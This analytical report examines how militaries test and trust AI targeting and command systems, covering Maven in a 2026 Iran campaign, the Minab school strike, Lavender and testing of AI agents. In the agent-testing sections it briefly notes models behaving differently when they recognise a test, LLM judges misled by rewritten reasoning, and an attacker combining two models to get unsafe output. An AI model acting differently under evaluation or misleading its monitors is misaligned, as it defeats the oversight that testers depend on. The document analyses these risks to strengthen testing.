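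Checking less often can also be sensible. Analysts have limited attention, and a commander may rightly want them to focus it where the software is weakest. Participants in the 1992 experiment were told to concentrate on their other two tasks, but also to catch what the computer missed. Checking less becomes a mistake when people no longer know how often the system fails, or when they check less in conditions where it fails more.

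The first of these can happen gradually. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and spots 16 of the errors. She comes to trust the software, so she checks only 100 of the next 1,000 outputs and finds one or two errors. The software now seems about ten times more reliable, although it hasn't changed. She could avoid this illusion by dividing the number of errors she finds by the number of outputs she checks, which gives about 1.6 per cent both times.

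So a record with few failures justifies trust only if somebody would have noticed the failures. An analyst who has thoroughly rechecked 300 random outputs from desert flights and found no errors has good evidence that this version of the software seldom fails in the desert. An analyst who has accepted 3,000 outputs without checking them has almost no evidence, and may well feel more confident. A favourable test report can replace personal experience if the tests covered the same version and conditions. The word "tested" alone was enough to sway the cadets, but it doesn't specify which version was tested or in what conditions.

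People can adjust to changing conditions they can see. On another drive in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, heavy rain, poor visibility and small swerves, together with a threat to cut participants' pay, lowered average trust from 5.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. The drivers spent 27 per cent of their time looking at the videos, down from 42 per cent, and took over the wheel more often. An analyst can likewise take more care when she sees snow on a screen. But if an enemy has discovered a new way to hide launchers, she has no such warning, and trust that the system's past performance justified may no longer be justified.

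A force can also lose the safety that a better system provides by taking more risks with it. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) points out that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to other cars than drivers without them. Staff who trust their targeting software may similarly approve more targets an hour or give each one less thought. The software would then be as reliable as its tests showed, but the decisions made with it would be less careful.

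### Training with known failures

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The West Point result doesn't overturn these findings, because nobody assigned some cadets to training and withheld it from others.

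However, training can mean warning people that a system is imperfect or exposing them to its failures, and warnings alone seem to do little. The participants in the 1992 experiment knew that the automation could fail, yet those with a computer whose reliability stayed constant caught far fewer failures than the other group. People stayed alert when the reliability kept changing. This suggests that encountering failures during work may do more than hearing about them, although the experiment varied the automation and not the training.

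The known failures that an instructor shows to analysts are most useful when they follow a pattern. *Oops, I Did It Again* suggests that people adapt more easily to a repeated failure than to varied ones. Analysts who know the pattern can concentrate on the pictures that need attention.

Such lessons can't prepare analysts for errors that follow no visible pattern, or for new forms of enemy deception. To measure how often analysts catch these errors, a unit could mix pictures with known answers into their ordinary work, including some that the software gets wrong. If ten analysts each saw 20 such errors and together caught 60 of the 200, their commander would learn that human checking removes about 30 per cent of them, whatever rate the unit had assumed. Christianson and colleagues similarly propose that forces keep evaluating the people who work with AI, as they do aircrew, and introduce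 new systems gradually during training.

The unit would have to mark the inserted pictures so that none could lead to a real strike. It would also have to tell analysts, as in a classroom, how much rarer failures are in normal use. To know whether the training had worked, the unit would have to count the good detections that analysts rejected as well as the errors they missed, because analysts who learned to dismiss every false alarm would have gained little if they also dismissed half of the real launchers.

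## What wartime use has shown

The performance of military AI is hard to measure in war. The side that dropped a bomb often can't visit the place it hit and may not learn for months what was there, whereas an instructor who slips test pictures into an analyst's work knows the right answers. That side also seldom has a comparison group, because commanders give useful software to everyone. Most of the data stay secret.

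Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets with the help of software, and investigators later find 30 mistakes. Judging whether the software helped or did harm requires knowing how many mistakes the same staff would have made without it. An earlier war is a poor comparison because the enemy, the weapons and the rules of engagement will all have changed. The true number of mistakes is probably also higher than 30, because investigators mostly hear about those that killed many people or that somebody filmed.

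Field records are more useful for working out how a failure happened. One carefully investigated accident can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but it can't show how common the fault is.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials credited Maven with helping to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

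Even these counts are ambiguous. The Pentagon's AI chief spoke of 13,000 targets, while Kane and Chaudhry write of 13,000 strikes. The two differ if some targets were hit by several missiles. "Generating" a target also may not mean finding one. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders say Central Command keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. If many of the first day's targets came from that list, the pace partly reflects years of earlier human work.

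None of this shows how accurate the targeting was. A staff could keep up the same pace whether 1 per cent or 10 per cent of its targets were mistakes. To estimate the error rate, somebody would have to examine a random sample of the 13,000 strikes and establish what each one hit.

The military's usual check after a strike, called a battle damage assessment, only partly answers this question. The first two of its three stages cover basic points such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A missile that destroys a school can pass on both points if staff targeted the building believing it was a barracks. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened.

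### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The law and security website Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this conflict. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cites a US official who said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump has said he doesn't think it was American.

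Counts of the dead differ. Airwars spent months identifying victims and produced the most detailed count. It named 157 people, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some reports treat as the total and others as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults. Early American reports gave at least 165 or at least 175. The chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran put the toll at more than 168 in March (UN News, 2026), but the mission's figure was 157 by September.

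The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Shalev reports that the mission's investigators wrote to the US government three times and got no reply.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). American databases continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

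The Americans had several chances to correct this. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had apparently identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the information had not been shared widely enough among the staffs and agencies involved. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, adds that a separate surveillance tool detected the changes but its findings never reached the database. Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website.

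The platform staff use to develop targets carried alerts that some of the intelligence was years out of date. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike. The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published findings confirming or refuting it.

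This many safeguards might have been enough if they had been independent of each other. But the reviewers who checked targets shortly before a strike relied on the old information that the people who listed the targets had used. Albergotti's military sources say such reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

Staff cuts may explain why nobody corrected the mistake. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon shrank its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered it to create in 2022. Wes Bryant, who ran the center's civilian harm assessments, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed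 Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Current and former officials said in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) that the dismantled programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year.

The cuts can't be the whole explanation, because the error predates them. The wall went up about a decade before the war, and Bryant says that when he worked at the Pentagon, people there already knew the no-strike list was out of date. A larger team might have found the school in time, though the larger teams in place before the cuts had missed it for years.

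### Maven's part in the strike

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked into whether AI models or other data software were to blame, but the Pentagon has not released their conclusion.

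Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say missed a new wall and entrance in satellite images or failed to record a school that anyone could have found online. They say the base would have been a deliberate target, which staff choose well in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a brief second-hand account.

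Both reports can be true. If people had listed the school as part of a military base and Maven ranked targets from that list, the software could have recommended the school without misidentifying anything. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made the analysts' mistake. The surveillance tool that noticed the changes gives this some support, but such a tool can prevent a mistake only if people act on its findings.

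Maven may also have contributed to the school strike by speeding up target preparation. If a staff can recheck 200 targets a day but software lets it prepare 1,000, it has to delay the other 800 or strike them unchecked. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Commanders could still have waited, and there is no public evidence on whether they would have struck the school that day without Maven. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but Maven could still have contributed. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

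The US military has made similarly deadly mistakes without Maven. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. These cases do not show whether people make such mistakes more or less often with Maven.

### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases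 itself.

These changes address the outdated data, but commanders reportedly had warnings already and bypassed them. More warnings could make this worse. If the software flags 300 of 1,000 targets and only five of those are civilian, a hurried staff will soon learn to click past the flags. Requiring a named person to recheck each flagged target before anyone may strike it would help more than adding warnings, though it would slow the campaign.

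Cohen's sources say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about what went wrong, although it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. They also say that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced that stage. The investigator submitted a report in April, but Central Command withheld it, and the official said the failures went back years and needed further study. In July, lawmakers demanded the report's release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

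The fault lay in how the target list, the software and the staff worked together, which operational testing is meant to examine. Testing Maven's image recognition before fielding would not have revealed it, because nothing public suggests that the recogniser failed. The platform would also have passed a test of whether it warned about old data. Testers could have planted 50 schools and clinics on a practice target list, labelled them as barracks, and counted how many were approved when staff had to process 1,000 targets in a day. An exercise can't fully reproduce the pressure of a war's first day, but it could have shown whether people ignored the alerts.

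Auditing the real list would have been simpler still, and analysts could have done it in peacetime with public maps and recent satellite images. If 1 per cent of the listed sites had become civilian buildings, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military keeps secret which strikes Maven's algorithms assisted, so Shabibi looked for the software's effect by comparing the periods before and after it arrived in Somalia. It reached Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. By then the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in the country for more than a decade, mainly against the militant group al-Shabaab. Civilian deaths rose after the software was introduced.

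This is evidence against the claim that Maven made targeting visibly safer. It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the deaths, because American policy in Somalia was changing at the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of the country an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. US Africa Command counted about 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. Even if each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as before, the increase alone would have raised deaths by about 80 per cent. Deaths per strike would be a better measure, but they also depend on whether the targets are lone commanders in the desert or groups of fighters near a village.

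Better reporting can also make harm appear to grow. Human rights groups investigated the Somali strikes more closely from about 2019, and Africa Command began publishing regular civilian casualty reports in 2020. If monitors had recorded 40 per cent of civilian deaths before Maven and 60 per cent afterwards, the recorded total would have risen by half even if the actual number had stayed the same.

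Secrecy about individual strikes, by contrast, could hide an effect in either direction. Suppose Maven assisted a fifth of the strikes and halved civilian deaths in those. If those strikes were otherwise typical, total deaths would fall by only 10 per cent, which nobody could distinguish from the effects of other changes. If Maven had instead raised deaths in those strikes by half, the 10 per cent rise in the total would be just as hard to detect.

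Iraq and Syria can't serve as comparisons without Maven, because it reached them in the same month. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration with the forces using it, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the other wars. The team could have used that freedom to randomly choose which drone flights used the software in the first months. If analysts had later reviewed the video from all the flights, the team would have had a fair comparison of missed people and false detections with and without it.

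Testing before fielding could at least have measured how well the algorithms distinguished men, women and children, which they reportedly did badly in early deployments. Total deaths depend on how many strikes commanders order and how much risk to civilians they accept, so testing could not have predicted them.

### Lavender and the 90 per cent

Israel's Lavender at least has a reported error rate. It rates people in Gaza by how closely their data, such as their communications, resemble those of known members of armed groups. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, in an investigation published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 per cent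 were correct.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants, and says analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person, mainly to check that the target was a man. These accounts of human review conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing what its rules required and the officers were describing what they remembered doing. The military has not published records showing how long reviewers took or how many names they rejected.

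If the 90 per cent figure is right, about 3,700 of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, though the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. If most of the people wrongly marked were men, checking that a target is a man would remove hardly any of these errors. The figure is uncertain because, with a sample of 300, the true error rate could be roughly 7 to 14 per cent, and because the checkers judged who was a militant from intelligence files that could also be wrong.

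The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communications resembled those of militants. Testers could have looked for this before the war by running the software on people known to belong to these groups. But according to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after testing it and learning that about one selection in ten was wrong, so a better test would not have prevented that decision.

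### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Official inquiries have given the public a much fuller account of the Patriot and *Vincennes* shootings, in which crews made opposite mistakes. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning from Iraq as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

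The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types found worldwide and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had trained to recognise generic threats, but not false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

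Ordinary trials could not have measured the rate of such errors. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot units, which may have given the system millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, an error too rare to turn up in testing could still kill someone.

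Testers could have looked for this failure deliberately by simulating a friendly jet with its identification equipment switched off, flying it towards a battery at many speeds and angles of descent, and recording when Patriot classified it as a missile. The board also found that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, so the Army already had evidence of one of the faults and had not fixed it.

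On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had correct data and misread it. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members, however, told the captain that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards them.

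According to the investigation, Aegis supplied altitude, speed and codes but left the crew to put them together, so the crew did not simply overrule a computer that had identified an airliner. One operator reported a military code that suggested an F-14 fighter. The code probably came from a different aircraft, because he had left his equipment set to the airport's location after the airliner moved away. Investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack then led the crew to distort what they saw. The case is therefore only partly one of algorithm aversion, since some of the crew seem to have believed they were following their instruments.

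The radar's recordings were accurate, so it would have passed a technical test. An operational test might have revealed the weakness in how people used it. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Testers could have given several crews a simulated gunboat battle, sent up an airliner from a shared airport during the fighting, and asked each crew whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. After the accident, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the large screens show key data such as altitude.

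Telling crews to trust their systems less might have kept the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, but it would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who needed to believe the altitude readings. Both crews needed practice at checking a specific piece of information against another source in the minute or so they had.

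## Whether testing keeps pace with new models and AI agents

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who oversaw Maven's first trials, recalls that the Air Force used to upgrade its command software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for developmental tests, operational tests and a limited release before the next block. He expects AI updates to arrive within hours or days.

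Such updates can quickly make a test report misleading. Suppose an army's recogniser finds 92 per cent of launchers in desert and 50 per cent in snow, and its developers retrain it on winter images. The new version finds 85 per cent in snow but only 80 per cent in desert. It is better on average but worse for a desert unit, whose test report still lists 92 per cent. Testers can catch this by rerunning the old tests, if they have time before the unit installs the update.

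AI agents can change without any update. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own information sources and tools. Many agents also store notes about their work and consult them later. After a month in use, an agent may be relying on notes that no tester has seen and using tools added after the tests. Models that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, which makes their results a less reliable guide to how they will behave in use.

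### Eight assumptions behind a test

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how AI agents affect testing for command and control, the work of directing forces. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly on American, British and NATO practice. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, which they sorted into four groups, and argue that all eight hold less well for AI agents.

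| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that a few cases can represent | It puts together new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | Testers know what kinds of input will arrive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay the same | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
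| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step shapes the next, and memory can link one run to another |
| Stability | Results hold until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents pass each other free text that nobody specified in advance |
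| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and step in in time | It adapts, delegates and works fast, which leaves the person more to follow and less time |

Many test plans sort cases into classes and try a few from each. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that recommends where to send units proposes two moves. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both count as "reassign a unit", so a tester who sorted cases by type of action might try only the harmless one.

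Long tasks also make an agent's behaviour harder to repeat. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance at each step of doing what it did last time, it will follow the same path through a 20-step task only 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰), and through a 50-step task 36 per cent. Different paths can still lead to the same answer, but testers can't assume they will.

Tests of single agents can also miss what happens when agents work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3 per cent of the time, but succeeded 43 per cent of the time by using them together. The attacker combined the models to cause harm, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military staff's own agents would fail together. But it shows that models that pass a safety test separately can still be unsafe in combination.

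Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses by comparing what the test methods require with how agents work. They ran no tests of their own, and secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems. How much the weaknesses matter also depends on the agent. If a force wipes an agent's memory every night, allows it five approved tools and gives it no helpers, most of the test methods' assumptions hold fairly well. A buyer can therefore make an agent easier to test by limiting it in these ways, but this also makes it less useful.

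### A shared map at sea

Another scenario in the paper describes a naval task group whose ships, aircraft and submarines share one map of everything around them. An agent keeps the map up to date from radar, acoustic sensors and allied reports. When it judges that the map has a gap, it decides which platform to ask to fill it. It also carries the map over from one watch to the next, so officers coming on duty don't have to start again.

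Suppose testers want to know how much radar jamming harms an AI agent's map of ships, so they run the same situation with and without jamming. When they jam the radar, the agent turns to allied reports, some of them hours old. The map gets worse, but the testers can't tell how much of the damage comes from losing the radar and how much from the agent's choice of replacement. To separate the two, they would have to log every source the agent consulted, repeat the trial many times, and choose the agent's sources for it in some runs. They would also need to place ships at known positions, because the agent's own record won't show the ships it missed.

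Its memory causes a different problem. Suppose that at two in the morning the agent detects something moving slowly near a fishing ground and concludes that it is a trawler. It stores this conclusion alongside the radar track. The officer who takes over at eight sees a trawler on the map, with nothing to indicate that nobody has actually looked at it. The agent may not send an aircraft to look either, because it no longer sees a gap there. (People made a similar mistake with the school in Minab, when they relied on an old database entry.)

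The software is still the version that the navy approved, so no rule requires a new test. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the system that testers examined, but remove the continuity that the navy bought the agent for. A less drastic remedy is to have the software mark every item as observed or inferred, with its source and time, which would help both the officer and the testers. Developers would have to build this in from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the origin of an old note. Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom record this information.

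### Claims that testing can still support

The paper concludes that public test methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They may support narrower claims once they mature. A tester could start by limiting the naval agent's role, for example to maintaining the map for up to six ships in open water, with no authority to give orders. Makers of self-driving cars similarly list the roads, speeds and weather their cars can handle. A navy will find such a list harder to write because an enemy has an incentive to create conditions that aren't on it.

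Testers could also assess how an agent reached its answer, as well as the answer itself. An agent might label a ship correctly only by luck, after consulting the wrong radar track. Reviewing every step is laborious, so developers increasingly give the job to another language model. Such judges are easy to mislead. In one study that the paper cites, researchers rewrote agents' stated reasoning but left their actions unchanged, and the judge's false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to sort cases for people to examine, not to certify a system.

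Separate software can enforce some rules by checking each of an AI agent's actions before it happens. A submarine that uses active sonar gives away its position, so a navy could have the software block any request from the agent to use active sonar until an officer approves. Testers can examine this software independently of the agent's plans. The method works only for rules that can be stated exactly, so it can't enforce an instruction such as "protect the task group."

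Finally, testers can measure how much the agent's behavior varies by running the same situation many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. They also need this measurement to judge whether a change is an improvement. The paper cites an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

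An agent could satisfy all these claims and still produce a misleading map, so testers would also have to measure the map's accuracy. The claims don't establish that an officer could supervise the agent, either. Richard and colleagues leave that question for later research, because nobody can say whether an officer relies on an agent too much until someone has measured how well it performs. They point out that a rising approval rate may mean that the recommendations have improved or that officers have stopped reading them, so a staff should record which recommendations its officers reject and why.

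### Evidence that expires

If an agent can change without a new version, its test results need an expiry date. Approval might lapse after 60 days, or sooner if somebody replaces the model, connects a tool or adds a helper agent. It could also lapse if the agent's behaviour moves outside the range testers measured. Each time approval lapsed, a named person would decide whether to retest the agent, restrict it or withdraw it.

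To detect a change in behaviour, testers can keep a frozen copy of the agent they approved and run it on a sample of the situations that the agent at sea has handled. Suppose the copy gives different answers in 4 per cent of cases when testers run it twice. In a sample of 200, the copy and the agent at sea would then differ in about eight cases even if the agent had not changed, and ten would be no cause for alarm. Thirty would show that the agent had changed. It might have changed for the better, for instance by learning which coastal radar gives false readings, so somebody would still have to look at the 30 cases.

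A change to the system doesn't always invalidate all earlier test results. If a vendor replaces the model, the old accuracy scores no longer apply, but tests of the separate sonar checker remain valid because the checker hasn't changed. Armed forces could also agree in advance on small changes that need only a short retest, as American regulators allow for medical devices.

Retesting can be fast if the test cases are ready. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure. If an expert needs two hours to check each trial, that is about 600 hours of work, or four people for a month. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent would take 37 people for a month. If new models arrive every month, testers have time to find common failures in one well-defined job, but hardly any force could search for rare ones at that pace.

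Richard and colleagues also recommend fielding systems gradually, but this works less well for agents than for fixed software. If a navy expands from one ship to ten, each agent builds up its own memory, and after a few months the navy has ten somewhat different systems. Frequent replacement also limits how much evidence can build up. A model that runs on one ship for 30 days without a failure has completed 720 hours, which by Littlewood and Strigini's formula justifies only even odds of another 720 without one. If the navy then installs a new model, most of that evidence no longer applies.

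### The 30-day target

In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that puts the American armed forces on roughly this schedule. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. It makes this speed a primary criterion for buying a model, but doesn't require every unit to switch to each new one.

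The strategy also orders the removal of "blockers" in areas including contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. In testing, "blockers" more likely refers to test requirements themselves than to obstacles to testing, because the same sentence describes them as things that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

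A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. It can't waive the operational testing that Congress requires before major weapons programmes enter full production, but it could presumably waive most of the detailed rules on testing AI, which come from the Pentagon's own manual and directive.

The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It tells officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for the mission, and to base future funding mainly on usage and mission effect. It does not list error rates, although a careful official could count them under mission effect.

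Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. If each vendor released a model every two months, testers would receive 48 models a year. If four people needed a month per model to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate in a single job, that test alone would occupy about 15 experts all year.

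### The June memorandum and the Agent Network

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, signed on 5 June 2026, has prompted opposite readings. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* emphasises a passage that requires testing, which it treats as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. The White House text supports both readings, since it calls for the most advanced models "without delay" and also states that agencies shall carry out testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It doesn't specify which requirement takes priority if a model is available but untested.

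Some of the memorandum's provisions would help testers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially change an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop a vendor from secretly replacing a tested model, though it wouldn't stop an agent's memory from growing. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and gave officials until early October to submit standard test methods for review.

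Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. This is slightly too harsh, since the memorandum makes the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence responsible for the test methods. But it doesn't establish who will run the tests. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month rule for new models to the memorandum, but the rule comes from the January strategy.

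Later that month the Pentagon launched the Agent Network, one of seven projects meant to set the pace for the strategy. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The network builds on Palantir's work for Maven. The January strategy had described the project as covering everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike. The June announcement is more restrictive, stating that the agents don't select or strike targets by themselves and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

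As with Maven, however, commanders will judge only what the software has filtered for them. A good test would therefore plant important reports in the data and count how many reach the commander, and also check the options the commander is shown.

The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It doesn't specify who will test the agents, what the agents must achieve to pass or which changes will require a retest. Those details may exist in classified plans. The strategy called for initial demonstrations of all seven projects by July, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' progress. A delay could be good news if testers asked for it, though nothing public indicates that they did.

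### Fewer testers and overseers

The Pentagon had already cut the office that oversees operational testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services run most operational tests, but the office reviews their test plans and reports to Congress on the results. It also wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI, which leaves out generative models, so the cuts left fewer staff who might write rules for testing them.

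A GAO audit in October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, found similar shortages in the Pentagon's programme for "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A division of the digital and AI office runs the programme, and its tasks include building trust through testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the programme's 64 lines of work were still unfinished.

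The council that coordinates this work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a set of generative AI tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), four parts of the department thought the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The auditors also heard complaints that bear directly on testing. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that vendors disclosed too little about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models.

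GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, while three didn't know whether there would be any. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Nine of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight bodies.

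GAO cautions that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with uncertainty in anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, so it can't show how the January strategy affected oversight.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's need for staff. The department agreed to both in an email. EconoTimes reported later in October that GAO still listed both recommendations as open, with no completion date.

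### What delay costs

The case for moving fast is stronger than some of the strategy's language suggests. Shanahan warns that an AI system without regular updates will become outdated, and that an enemy will learn to corrupt it until it is worse than having no AI at all. Maven's early failures in snowy Ukraine support at least the first warning. With a two-year test cycle, a force would have gone two winters without the retraining that raised Maven's scores.

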